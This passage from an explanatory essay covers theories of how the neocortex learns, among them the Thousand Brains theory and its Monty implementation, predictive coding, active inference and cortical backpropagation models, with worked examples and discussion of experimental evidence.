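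The weaker form still makes innate motives hard to explain. If the cortex had a ready-made representation of a face in a known position, genes could attach a reward to it. They can't do this for a concept a person learns at age ten, because no gene could have identified beforehand which neurons would represent it.

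## How does the Thousand Brains theory say the neocortex learns, and does it work in machines?

The Thousand Brains theory is a detailed proposal for how the neocortex learns about particular things from experience. Jeff Hawkins and his collaborators have worked on it for about a decade and have implemented part of it in a computer program called Monty.

In the standard account of vision, the cortex recognises objects in stages. Early regions detect edges, later ones combine them into contours, and only regions near the end of the chain respond to whole objects. Hawkins thinks columns in every region learn whole objects, even in the first regions to receive signals from the eyes and skin. Each column gets input from a patch of retina or skin smaller than most objects, so it has to combine what it senses over many movements. A person's knowledge of a coffee cup would then be spread across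 thousands of columns, each with its own model of the cup, which is where the theory gets its name. The theory depends on columns being real units, which is disputed.

### How a column learns an object

Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017), in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World*, set out the idea as a network model. A column that receives signals from one fingertip gets information about both what the fingertip feels and how it is moving. The column uses the movement signals to track the fingertip's position in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. Neuroscientists call this path integration, and it is the same method as dead reckoning in navigation. For example, if the fingertip is on the rim of a cup, 9 centimetres above the base, and slides down 3 centimetres, the column updates the height to 6.

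To learn the cup, the column links each feature to the location where it occurred, such as an edge at 9 centimetres and a smooth wall at 6. It does this by Hebbian learning, in which cells that are active together strengthen their connections. To recognise the cup later, the column uses these links to find every stored object and location that fits the first sensation. When the finger moves, the column shifts each possible location by the same amount as the finger and rules out those where the stored feature doesn't match the new sensation.

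Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, assign these jobs to particular layers of the cortex. Layer 4 receives the feature and layer 6a represents the location, with connections running both ways between them. Layer 3 combines layer 4's activity over many touches to represent the whole object. Activity in layers 4 and 6a should therefore change with every movement, while layer 3's should stay the same until the finger moves to a different object.

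Someone touching a cup with one fingertip may need many touches to recognise it, but someone who grasps it with a whole hand usually recognises it at once. The theory explains the difference by "voting" between columns, through long-range connections that join their layer 3 cells. While a person handles a cup, the cells that represent it in different columns become linked. If some columns later identify the cup, their activity makes the others favour it too. If no column can identify the object alone, the links favour objects that fit the evidence from every column. Columns for touch and sight could vote together, because both would represent the same whole objects.

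### Four bottles in the dark

A small invented example shows the procedure at work. Suppose a column has learned four bottles, each with a texture at four heights.

| Bottle | Height 1 (bottom) | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 (top) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | smooth | smooth | ridged | dented |
| B | smooth | ridged | smooth | dented |
| C | ridged | smooth | ridged | smooth |
| D | dented | smooth | smooth | ridged |

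A, B and D each have two smooth bands, one ridged and one dented. They differ only in how the bands are arranged, so a simple list of textures isn't enough to distinguish them.

Bottle B stands upright in a dark room, and a finger touches it at the bottom. The column has no information about which bottle this is or how high the finger is, so it starts with 16 possibilities. In the next table, "A2" means height 2 on bottle A.

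| Movement | Sensation | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
| First touch | smooth | A1, A2, B1, B3, C2, C4, D2, D3 |
| Up one | ridged | A3, B2, C3, D4 |
| Up one | smooth | B3, C4 |
| Up one | dented | B4 |

After two touches the column still can't rule out any bottle, but it has only one possible location left on each. It identifies the bottle after four touches.

Now suppose three fingers, each with its own column, touch heights 2, 3 and 4 of the same bottle at once. The lowest feels ridges, which leaves five possibilities (A3, B2, C1, C3 and D4). The middle finger feels a smooth band, which leaves eight. The top finger feels a dent, which leaves A4, B4 and D1. If the columns compare only the names of bottles, they can rule out C but no other bottle. But if all three fingers move down by one, the top finger goes from a dent to a smooth band, which can happen only on bottle B, so one grasp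 and one movement are enough to identify the bottle.

The columns could identify bottle B without the movement if they also compared locations. The top finger is two heights above the lowest, so given the top finger's possible locations, the lowest must be at A2, at B2, or in the empty space under bottle D. Only B2 is on the lowest finger's own list. Hawkins and his co-authors describe the brain's voting in terms of objects, while Monty's modules also exchange locations.

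Real objects are harder to identify than these bottles because they can lie at any angle, which multiplies the possibilities. Under this strict rule, one misread touch would also eliminate the right answer for good.

### Grid cells and what nobody has observed

To do all of this, the column must represent where its patch of skin or retina is on the object. The candidate mechanism is based on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex (a region next to the hippocampus) that represent an animal's location in its surroundings. As a rat crosses a floor, each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular pattern. The combined activity of many grid cells identifies the rat's location, and the rat's own movements update that activity.

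Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex track the body's location in a room. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, proposed that every column of the neocortex contains similar cells. These would track the location of a fingertip on a cup, or of a patch of retina on whatever the eye is looking at.

Two arguments support the proposal that every cortical column represents location using cells like grid cells. The first is that people can predict what they will feel when they move a finger over a familiar object, and it is hard to see how they could do so without representing where the finger is. This is a good argument that the brain represents the finger's location, but a weaker one that every column does, because one part of the brain could calculate the location and pass predictions to the rest. The second is that grid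 cells already represent location and are complicated, so evolution could more easily reuse them than produce an equivalent. This makes the proposal plausible, but it is an inference rather than direct evidence that such cells exist in every column.

There is some indirect evidence for the theory. Researchers have found grid-like activity in several parts of the human and animal neocortex. Layer 6 receives information about movement, even in the primary visual cortex, and has many connections to and from layer 4. The closest match is a 2025 experiment by Yu and colleagues, who showed people coloured circles arranged within a larger object. The parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, showed grid-like responses to the circles' relative positions. The experiment concerned only one region and did not identify the layer responsible. In an appendix, Hawkins and colleagues concede that "there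 remains no conclusive evidence of object-centric reference frames in all cortical columns", or of grid cells in layer 6.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who are not part of Hawkins's group, also think grid responses may be universal in the brain (*Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, 2022). They describe their own account of what these cells do in sensory cortex as speculative.

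### Objects made of other objects

The original theory included little about how higher and lower regions of the cortex work together, or about the thalamus. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay released an extension in July 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

If a reader tilts her head by 20 degrees, the letters on her retina turn by almost as much, yet she reads on without difficulty. Somewhere between the eye and her stored knowledge of letters, the brain must correct for the tilt. In an extension of the Thousand Brains theory, Hawkins and his co-authors propose that the thalamus does this. They suggest that each relay cell in the visual thalamus receives several signals and passes on one at a time, and that feedback from layer 6b of the cortex selects which one. On the traditional view, each relay cell passes on the signal from a single cell in the retina.

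In one illustration, six retinal cells form a ring around a seventh. A vertical line activates the top, centre and bottom cells. If the eye rotates by 60 degrees, the line falls on a different pair in the ring. Each outer relay cell in the thalamus then switches to the neighbouring input, so the cortex receives the same pattern as before. The thalamus would correct movement signals in the same way, and layer 5 would make the opposite correction to commands sent to the muscles.

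Anatomists have found that relay cells often have connections from several retinal cells, although each seems to pass on the activity of only one. In a 1999 experiment with monkeys in a tilting chair, some cells in the primary visual cortex responded to an edge the same way whatever the animal's angle. Both findings fit the proposal, but neither shows that the thalamus makes the correction, since the visual cortex might do it with help from other regions.

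The other half of the extension deals with objects that contain other objects, as most do. When a cup has a logo on it, a column in a lower region represents the logo while a column in a higher region, receiving input from the same spot, represents the cup. Layer 3 of the lower column sends its output to layer 4 of the higher one, which treats the logo as a feature at that location on the cup. Layer 6a of the higher column sends a signal back down that predicts the logo and the location on it that should now be in view.

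The columns learn these links one location at a time, so they can learn a logo that bends halfway along or grows larger toward one end. People learn such variations in a few glances, but a single record of the logo's position, angle and size on the cup couldn't capture a bend.

The columns also need the angle between the logo and the cup. If the eye is at 30 degrees to the cup and 120 degrees to the logo, the difference is 90 degrees. Tilting the head by 20 degrees might change the two angles to 50 and 140, but the difference would still be 90, so the difference is worth storing. Hawkins and his co-authors think the thalamus calculates it, because signals about both angles converge there. They say they have no detailed account of how, and they offer only a best guess about relative size.

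On this view, when a person attends to an object and one of its parts, a higher region represents the object and a lower region represents the part. When someone looks at a dog, the higher region may represent the dog and the lower one its head. A moment later, the higher region may represent the head and the lower one an eye. The higher region therefore doesn't handle more complicated things than the lower one, and two regions can cover many levels of detail by representing them in turn.

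### How Monty works

The Thousand Brains Project began at Numenta, the private company where Hawkins and his colleagues developed the theory, and is now a non-profit funded by the Gates Foundation and others. Its main product is Monty, an open-source program named after Vernon Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty's design.

Monty has sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. In most experiments the sensor is a simulated camera that records the colour and depth of a small patch of an object. The sensor module works out where the centre of the patch is, which way the surface faces there and how it curves. It puts these into a message with a standard format, which must contain a location and an orientation measured from a common reference point such as the body. The message can also include a confidence rating, the sender's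 identity and features such as colour. Only the sensor modules depend on the kind of sensor, so a learning module could handle messages from a camera and a touch sensor in the same way.

A learning module corresponds to a cortical column. It stores each object as a set of points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates and records the surface direction and other features at each point. It doesn't simulate neurons or grid cells. The team chose this form because it is easy to inspect, and says it doesn't believe the brain stores objects this way.

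During recognition, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one combines an object, a rotation of that object and a location on it. The module works out the possible rotations from the first observation. If a surface faces 110 degrees in the room, and the stored surface at some point on a mug faces 20 degrees, then a finger at that point implies that the mug has turned by 90 degrees. In three dimensions the calculation uses rotation matrices:

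R(object) = R(sensed) × R(stored)⁻¹.

For most points this gives two rotations, since the module can't tell which way along a curve is "up". It never has to search through a list of angles it has seen before, which is why it can recognise objects at new ones. After each movement v, it turns the movement into the object's own coordinates and adds it to the old location x:

x(new) = x(old) + R(object)⁻¹ × v.

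Unlike the bottle example, Monty can work with imperfect sensations because it keeps a running score for each hypothesis. A perfect match in surface direction adds 1 to the score. The opposite direction subtracts 1, as does the lack of a surface near the expected location in the stored model. Matching features such as colour can add up to 1 more, but mismatches subtract nothing, so each movement changes a score by between −1 and +2.

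Suppose Monty has learned a red mug and now senses a blue one. If the shape matches perfectly after each of ten movements, the mug scores 10 × 1 = 10. A stored blue bowl might match in both shape and colour five times and have no surface in the right place the other five. It would score 5 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 5, so the mug scores higher despite the colour mismatch. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that colour can still mislead the program, because points for one hypothesis put the others at a relative disadvantage.

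When several modules vote, each sends out its hypotheses with the scores rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a module with more observations doesn't dominate. The program shifts the locations in these hypotheses to allow for the distance between the sensors, as in the three-finger example.

Learning modules can also direct movement by sending the motor system a "goal state", which specifies a target position and orientation for the sensor. A module overlays its models of the two most likely objects and selects the point on the first that is farthest from the second. If the first is a mug and the second is a soup can, this point is on the mug's handle. The sensor then moves there to check. If several modules send goal states at once, the motor system acts on the one with the highest confidence.

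### Tests on household objects

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reported the first measurements of Monty's abilities. The researchers used 77 household objects from a standard robotics collection, including cups, cutlery and boxes, and presented each one alone in a simulator. Monty learned each object from 14 angles, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. During learning, the researchers gave it each object's name and true orientation.

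In the main tests, Monty had to name the object and estimate its rotation. The noise included random errors in the sensed location, with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. In the last and hardest condition, every object appeared the same bright blue all over.

| Condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Angles seen in learning | 98.6% | 0° |
| Added noise | 95.1% | 3° |
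| New random angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new angles | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new angles, all blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty learned the objects without noise, random angles or false colours. Random guessing would be right about 1.3 percent of the time, so its 73 percent accuracy without useful colour is good evidence that the program relies mainly on shape. When the researchers compared its scores for ten of the objects, the cutlery, boxes and cups formed separate groups, and a yellow cup was closer to the other cups than to a yellow sugar box.

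Some objects look the same after a rotation, such as a plain bowl turned on its base. When Monty couldn't tell several rotations apart by exploring further, it reported them all as equivalent, and the researchers measured the error from the one closest to the true rotation. This scoring could have hidden mistakes, so they checked whether the stored shapes coincided at the angles reported as equivalent, and the shapes mostly did.

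Most of the benefit of intelligent movement came from a simple rule of following the curves of a surface, such as the rim of a mug. A finger-like sensor that did this was more accurate and reached a confident answer more often than a fixed camera whose view wandered at random. Adding goal states, which direct deliberate movements, raised the sensor's accuracy only from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. Leadholm and colleagues expect deliberate movements to matter more in harder tasks, which is reasonable but untested. Voting had a larger effect on speed. With more sensors and learning modules, Monty needed far fewer steps, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

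### Comparison with deep learning

The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, a widely used kind of neural network for images. One network started from random weights, and another had already trained on 14 million photographs before the researchers adapted it to the 77 objects. For these tests, they left out the added noise. They also ran Monty without goal states and with its camera in one fixed position, so that neither system could look round the back of an object.

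After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50 percent of them at new angles, compared with about 30 percent for the network that started from random weights. After eight views, Monty identified 88 percent. The pretrained network learned to name objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at estimating rotation. Monty's own estimates were also poor, with a mean error of 46 degrees after eight views. The table above gives medians, which a minority of very large errors would barely change.

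In another test, the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, without revisiting earlier ones. The pretrained transformer showed catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Monty lost only a little accuracy, mainly because similar objects became easier to confuse as it learned more objects.

The researchers estimate that Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to learn than the pretrained network did. It also recognised objects more accurately for a given amount of computation.

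Leadholm and colleagues took some care to make these comparisons fair. They tuned the networks' settings extensively, gave both systems the same set of viewing angles, and say they don't mean to show that Monty is better than all other learning systems. But Monty's designers built three-dimensional geometry into it. It receives exact locations and surface directions, and it has formulas for rotating objects. The transformers had to learn how objects look from different angles from pictures alone, usually 14 of each object. The researchers also trained them without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures, so that both systems' data would match.

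The figure of 528 million also includes all the computation used in the network's original training on more than 21,000 categories. Engineers can reuse the trained network for many tasks, so someone who adapts it to 77 household objects doesn't have to repeat that computation.

The test of forgetting also favours Monty's design. Monty creates a separate model for each object, so learning a fork doesn't alter its record of a bowl. Leadholm and colleagues have a fair reply to the complaint that Monty simply uses more memory. Monty ended up with only about 4 million stored values, against 86 million in the transformer, and an earlier model with reference frames and a fixed capacity also resisted forgetting. But the test compared Monty with an ordinary transformer, which lacked the methods engineers have developed to reduce forgetting.

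Because Monty stores a separate model for each object, the computation it needs to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of objects stored, so 77,000 objects would take about a thousand times as much as 77. The team hopes to reduce this by merging models and reusing their parts. It is not yet known whether Monty would still resist forgetting if its models shared parts.

Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty's performance only with transformers. A comparison with another system that has built-in geometry would be more informative. Robots have long used similar methods to find their position on a map, keeping many hypotheses and updating them as they move. The paper names a robotic system from 2014 as the closest earlier work on recognising objects this way and lists several differences, but doesn't compare the two systems' performance. The experiments are therefore good evidence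 that reference frames and movement allow fast learning of rigid shapes, but weaker evidence that Monty's version improves on other methods that use them.

### What Monty has in place of drives

Monty has no reward function and does not learn which outcomes are good. Its programmers wrote the rules that move its sensors. The fixed camera turns at random and reverses if its view slips off the object. The finger-like sensor follows the object's curves. Goal states send either sensor to the spot that best separates the two leading hypotheses about the object. An episode ends when one hypothesis is far enough ahead or after a maximum number of steps, usually 500.

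The closest thing in an animal would be curiosity, though Monty's version covers only an object's identity and orientation. Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty to the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats, which learned the layout of mazes without reward. The comparison supports the idea that a learner can acquire knowledge without reward, but the rats had their own reasons to walk around the maze, whereas programmers had to build in what makes Monty explore.

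The theory also complicates the claim that the neocortex has no goals of its own. As far as anatomists know, every column sends signals to areas that control movement, and Hawkins and colleagues think that a column produces movements to reach goals defined by its models. These goals are means to something else, such as getting a better view of a handle. In a longer example from Clay and colleagues, a person has an "innate requirement" to feel more energetic. A module that models alertness turns this into the goal of making coffee, another that models the kitchen turns that into a visit to the coffee machine, and so on down to movements of the hand. Clay and colleagues don't say what would supply the innate requirement. In Hawkins's division of the brain, it would come from the old brain, which has no equivalent in Monty.

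Monty hasn't needed a reward signal so far because its only task is recognition. The team intends to have later versions change their surroundings and learn by reinforcement, which will require someone to decide what to reward. Monty's harmlessness today is therefore poor evidence for Hawkins's reassuring view of AI risk.

### What Monty has not yet shown

The published experiments cover single, rigid, motionless objects in a simulator. Leadholm and colleagues did not test actions that alter the world or learning without labels, although they consider the latter central to the design and the program has a mode for it. They also left voting between different senses for later, though it should work in principle.

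The project has since moved on to some of these problems. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty*, a video history from December 2025, has chapters on compositional models, the behaviour of objects, ultrasound and a robot hackathon. But the August 2026 revision of the theory still relies on the 2025 experiments for its claims about machines. According to the revision, the learning of compositional objects, which is the main subject of the extension, has yet to be tested in a computer model.

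The largest gap is between learning household objects and abstract thought. Hawkins argues that the cortex uses reference frames for everything it knows, including mathematics and ideas about society. Brain scans provide a little evidence for this, showing grid-like activity when people reason about abstract relations, such as other people's positions in a social hierarchy. But it is unclear what would count as a location or a movement in an abstract space. Clay and colleagues suggest that a module could learn the structure of the space, so that a melody might have one dimension and a family tree a different structure. Monty's modules come with three dimensions built in, and nobody has reported one that learned a different kind of space.

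### Is this how the cortex works?

Even a much more capable Monty would provide little evidence about how the brain works. Its modules store coordinates in a form that its developers don't attribute to neurons, and they could work equally well if no animal's cortical columns had reference frames. Evidence that the theory describes the brain has to come from experiments on brains.

Many neuroscientists would object first to the claim that early sensory regions represent whole objects. Decades of recordings have found cells that respond to edges in the primary visual cortex, and cells that respond to objects only in much later regions. Hawkins and his co-authors answer that experimenters usually showed animals simple patterns, or objects too large for a column in an early region to model. They also point to border-ownership cells in the first two visual regions, which respond to an edge differently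 depending on which side of it the object lies. These cells respond too quickly for signals from higher regions to be the whole explanation. This shows that early regions have some information about objects beyond the edges themselves, but it is far from showing that a column there has a complete model of an object such as a cup.

The theory may also be hard to refute. Its proponents say that failing to find grid cells in the neocortex would not disprove its main claims, because columns might build reference frames in some other way. They also warn that cells for three-dimensional space may not fire in a recognisable grid, that the cells would lie in deep layers where recording is difficult, and that animals would have to be awake and handling familiar objects. These points are reasonable, but together they would make a negative result easy to explain away for some time.

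The extension is easier to test. If the thalamus corrects for orientation, a border-ownership cell that responds to one edge of a familiar object should keep responding to that edge when the object turns, even though the edge lies at a different angle on the retina. The same cell should stop responding when a plain pattern of stripes turns. The theory also implies that when someone attends to the logo on a cup, neighbouring regions should represent the logo and the cup at the same time. The feedback connections that end in layer 6 of a lower region should join only columns that receive input from overlapping patches of the retina or skin.

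Hawkins and his co-authors say two earlier findings support their theory: the relay cells with several inputs and the tightly clustered feedback connections in layer 6. They say they worked out that both must exist, then found them in published research. This is better than fitting a theory to known facts, but outsiders can't check the order of events, and a search for supporting studies may miss those that don't support the theory.

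Bennett (2020), in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, argues that several leading theories of cortical circuits, including Hawkins's earlier theory of how the cortex learns sequences, had not explained how the cortex holds information in mind across a delay, how columns coordinate on precise timescales, or how attention changes sensory signals. His criticism doesn't address the Thousand Brains theory directly, but the 2025 extension of that theory makes attention more important. Something must direct each region to the right level for the higher one to represent the dog while the lower one represents its head.

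## What do other theories say the neocortex learns, and where do they put goals?

The Thousand Brains theory has several rivals. Most address how the cortex learns but not what the animal wants. Active inference is the exception, because it treats wants as a kind of prediction. If it is right, there may be no clear division between a cortex that learns and lower structures that supply its goals.

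### Predictive coding

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and that the lowest area predicts the image from the eyes. Predictions travel down and errors travel up. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, describe the result as a generative model of the world, meaning one that can produce the sensations a given cause would lead to.

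The calculation is easiest to follow with one pixel and one neuron. Let I be the brightness of the pixel, r the activity of a neuron that represents a possible cause, and U the strength of the connection between them. The network predicts a brightness of U × r, so the error is

e = I − U × r.

The network first adjusts the neuron's activity. The area above also predicts what this activity should be, and we can call its prediction p. If both errors count equally, each step is

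r(new) = r + k × [U × e + (p − r)],

where k sets the size of the step. Suppose I = 10, U = 2, r = 3, p = 2 and k = 0.1. The network predicts a brightness of 6, so the error is 4, and

r(new) = 3 + 0.1 × [2 × 4 + (2 − 3)] = 3.7.

The prediction rises to 7.4 and the error falls to 2.6. After many such steps the activity settles at 4.4, where the pull from the image exactly balances the pull from above. The prediction is then 8.8, which leaves an error of 1.2. This remaining error changes the connection, at a slower rate of 0.01:

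U(new) = U + 0.01 × e × r = 2 + 0.01 × 1.2 × 4.4 ≈ 2.05.

The same activity would now predict a brightness of about 9.0. The network learns from the image alone, without any reward.

Rao and Ballard used the theory to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one. In photographs, a short piece of line usually belongs to a longer line, so a higher area can predict the middle of a long line well, leaving little error. Rao and Ballard trained a network on patches of natural photographs, and 28 of its 32 error units behaved like these cells. When they cut the feedback from the level above, only five still did.

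Experiments on mice provide more direct evidence. Jordan and Keller put mice on a treadmill that controlled the speed of a moving pattern, then briefly stopped the pattern while the mice were running. According to *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, most of the cells they recorded in layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex became more excited, while almost all those in layer 5 became less excited. The upper layers might signal errors. Solyga and Keller (2025), in *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex*, extended this work to hearing by linking a mouse's running to sounds as well as images. *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability* reports responses in the parietal cortex that grew with the difference between the expected and actual touch on a mouse's whiskers.

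A stricter test in mice and monkeys produced evidence against the theory. The animals became used to a sequence of three identical patterns followed by a different one, then sometimes saw four identical patterns. The fourth pattern was unexpected but matched the one before it, so cells that responded to it could not be responding merely to a change. *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* reports that only higher areas fired in response to the surprise. More than half of all neurons responded most to the usual change at the end of the sequence, which the animals should have learned to predict. The experimenters also manipulated inhibitory cells and found no evidence that the cortex subtracts predictions from its input.

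Fast electrical rhythms in the visual cortex of mice did grow stronger after the same kind of surprise, even in early areas. The cortex may therefore signal errors through the timing of activity, whereas Rao and Ballard's model uses firing rates.

The animals watched passively in the sequence experiments, but on the treadmill their own movement created the expectation. *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* calls movement the strongest source of predictions, because people and animals experience its effects throughout life. The evidence is therefore best for predictions about the results of movement, and much weaker for the claim that every area subtracts whatever it can predict.

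### Adding actions

Rao now thinks the original theory should have included movement. *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex* (Rao, 2024) proposes that each cortical area contains two networks. A state network estimates facts the animal can't sense directly, such as its location in a building, and an action network chooses what to do next. The action can be a movement or a mental step, such as going up one generation in a family tree. The state network receives a copy of each action and predicts its consequences. Higher areas change what the lower ones compute, so a decision to open a door can set up the movements that open it.

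Like Hawkins, Rao bases his theory partly on evidence that almost every cortical area has motor outputs. He also cites an experiment in which mice learned that pressing a lever produced a tone. When the experimenters left out the tone, many cells in the auditory cortex began firing about 200 milliseconds before the movement, and their activity peaked when the tone should have come. In another experiment, the movements of a mouse's face predicted about a third of the activity of some 10,000 neurons in its visual cortex. A similar study in monkeys did not find this, and Rao acknowledges that much of the theory still needs testing.

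The state networks learn from prediction errors, as in the original theory, but the action networks need something that makes one outcome better than another. In one simulation, a program had to cross a building made of repeated rooms. It received a large reward at its destination and a small penalty for each step. To plan, it used its internal model to try out random sequences of four high-level actions, such as going to a particular corner of a room. It carried out the first action of the best sequence, then planned again. It could reuse the same actions when the destination changed.

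The programmers chose the destination and the rewards, and Rao doesn't explain what would supply them in an animal. In an interview, *Rajesh Rao reflects on predictive brains, neural interfaces and the future* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he described learning to model the world as a goal of the brain, though perhaps not the only one. But a goal in this sense is only the standard by which learning improves the model, and it doesn't determine where an animal will go once the model is good.

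Hawkins and colleagues count Rao's theory among those that rely too heavily on a hierarchy of areas. Their theory and Rao's differ on how the cortex represents objects, but both need a source of goals.

### Active inference and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things perceive and act in ways that keep a quantity called free energy low. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise. The surprise of a sensation is −ln(p), where p is the sensation's probability under the animal's model, so less probable sensations have higher surprise.

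Active inference applies the principle to behaviour. An animal can reduce a prediction error by changing its prediction or by changing the world until the prediction comes true. On this account, the brain raises an arm by predicting the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes move the muscles until the feeling matches. The theory also treats preferences as expectations. An animal that wants food has a model in which it is usually well fed, and it acts to make that true.

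The standard objection is that an animal that wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be hard to predict. But animals explore, and people pay to be surprised by films and magic tricks.

Friston and his supporters reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects to experience. Suppose its model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. If it stays in the room, it will certainly be hungry, with a surprise of −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.303. If it goes out, it finds food seven times in ten, and the average surprise is

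0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.76.

So the animal should leave the room. Active inference also scores actions by the information they provide. If looking outside would reveal which of two equally likely trees has fruit, that action gains ln(2) ≈ 0.69 on the same scale. This gives the animal a reason to explore before it finds anything to eat.

The reply answers the objection only because the animal expects to be fed. If the two probabilities were reversed, the same formula would keep the animal in the room until it starved. An ordinary reward function would also produce the original choice if it gave −0.105 for being fed and −2.303 for being hungry, which are the logarithms of the two probabilities. The theory combines goals and perception in one objective, but something still has to set the probabilities, and for basic needs the obvious candidate is evolution.

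These expectations also differ from ordinary beliefs. If "I am fed" were an ordinary belief, a hungry animal would give it up, because it has good evidence that it is hungry. For the theory to work, some expectations must resist evidence so that the animal changes the world instead of the expectation, which makes them work much like drives.

The dark-room problem is easier to understand if we distinguish between learning from prediction errors and wanting to reduce them. A weather program that learns from its errors uses them only to improve its forecasts. A robot rewarded for accurate forecasts might well move to a desert, where the weather is easier to predict. Predictive coding requires only learning from errors. Byrnes regards such learning in the neocortex as uncontroversial but is undecided about whether people also have a general drive to reduce prediction error. People dislike being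 confused, which suggests that they do, but they also look for novelty.

Evidence of error signals in the cortex therefore doesn't show that wants are predictions. Behaviour is also a poor test, because almost any choice can minimise surprise under some set of expectations. A useful test would have to measure the animal's expectations independently, before it chose.

### Backpropagation in the cortex

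Engineers train most artificial neural networks by backpropagation. They compare the network's output with a target, then work backward through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. This works very well in computers, but it is hard to see how neurons could do it. Its usual form requires exact copies of the forward connections to carry the backward signals, and it alternates between forward and backward passes.

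Several models of the cortex approximate backpropagation. Some rely on pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, which receive signals on separate sets of branches called dendrites. In these models, inhibition from nearby cells cancels the part of the input that the network has predicted. The input that remains on the dendrite is the error, which determines how the cell changes its connections.

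In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) object that this requires inhibitory cells to copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly. In their simulations, models of this kind also failed to scale beyond two cortical areas. Their own model uses pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 for errors and separate ones in layer 5 for representations. Its connections between areas follow measurements from macaque visual cortex. It learned motor control and memory tasks, and they report that it scaled to many areas about as well as ordinary artificial networks.

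The simulations show that a circuit with many features of the cortex could learn this way. Most of the evidence that the cortex does so comes from mismatch responses like those in the treadmill experiment, which predictive coding also explains. Max and colleagues point out that the two theories are closely related. Once activity in a predictive coding network has settled, its errors have the same structure as those in backpropagation. But the connections usually change by different amounts than in backpropagation, because the activity changed as the network settled.

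A small invented network shows why this could matter. One unit represents a boiling kettle and predicts both a whistle and steam. The input and every connection strength are 1. Then the whistle breaks, so the correct values are 0 for the whistle and 1 for steam. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation weakens the connection into the kettle unit and the one from it to the whistle, each to 0.9. The network's next whistle prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is closer to correct. But its steam prediction also falls to 0.9, although the steam hasn't changed.

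If the activity settles first, the kettle unit drops from 1 to 2/3, a compromise between its input and the two correct values. At that level it predicts too little steam, so learning strengthens the steam connection while weakening the other two. Next time the network predicts a whistle of 0.92 and steam of 0.99. One step corrects the whistle prediction less than backpropagation does, but it also disturbs the steam prediction, which was already right, much less. The unwanted change in steam is about 16 percent of the wanted change in the whistle, compared with 53 percent under backpropagation.

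In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed that when the brain learns, neurons first settle into the activity that learning should produce, and synapses then change to make that activity last. They called this prospective configuration. Max and colleagues' model has no separate settling phase, and its synapses change continuously. Real neurons respond with a delay, so each cell's output in the model depends partly on how fast its voltage is changing, which lets a slow cell signal early where its voltage is heading.

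Whichever version is right, the learning rule doesn't determine its own target. The network learns to predict if the target is the next sensation, and to classify if the target is a label supplied by a person. The same rule could also train an estimate of future reward if something outside the rule supplied the reward.

### Dileep George's structured models

Dileep George worked on an earlier theory of the neocortex at Numenta, then co-founded the AI company Vicarious. His models learn from few examples because they start with strong assumptions about how the world is organised. His vision model at Vicarious represents a shape's outline separately from its surface. It passes signals up and down its levels to determine which letter each piece of outline belongs to, even when letters overlap.

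George and his colleagues tested it on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs. They reported in *Science* in 2017 that it solved 66.6 percent of reCAPTCHAs, a widely used kind, after learning from a few clean examples of each character. Researchers usually consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1 percent. Deep networks could also solve these puzzles but needed far more training data. This is good evidence that the built-in assumptions help with letters, though a program can read letters well without working as the cortex does.

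A later model from George's group learns maps from ambiguous sensations. For example, a building might have two identical white doors, where the one after a blue carpet leads to a kitchen and the one after a red carpet leads to a storeroom. A program with a single state for "white door" can only give each room a probability of one half. With two copies of that state, one for each carpet, it can predict every room correctly.

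The program adjusts its states to maximize the probability of the sequences it has experienced. This is another way to learn by prediction, but it sends no error signals between levels. The finished map doesn't mark any room as a goal, so someone has to set the kitchen as the destination to make the program plan a route.

On 25 February 2026, George became head of AI at the Astera Institute, which supports research on neuroscience and AI. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, said Astera would commit more than $1 billion to brain-inspired AGI research over the coming decade. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, George's former colleague at Google DeepMind, is leading the work on world models. Astera (2025) had already announced more than $600 million over a decade for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain represents faces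 and objects. It is unclear from the two announcements whether the sums overlap.

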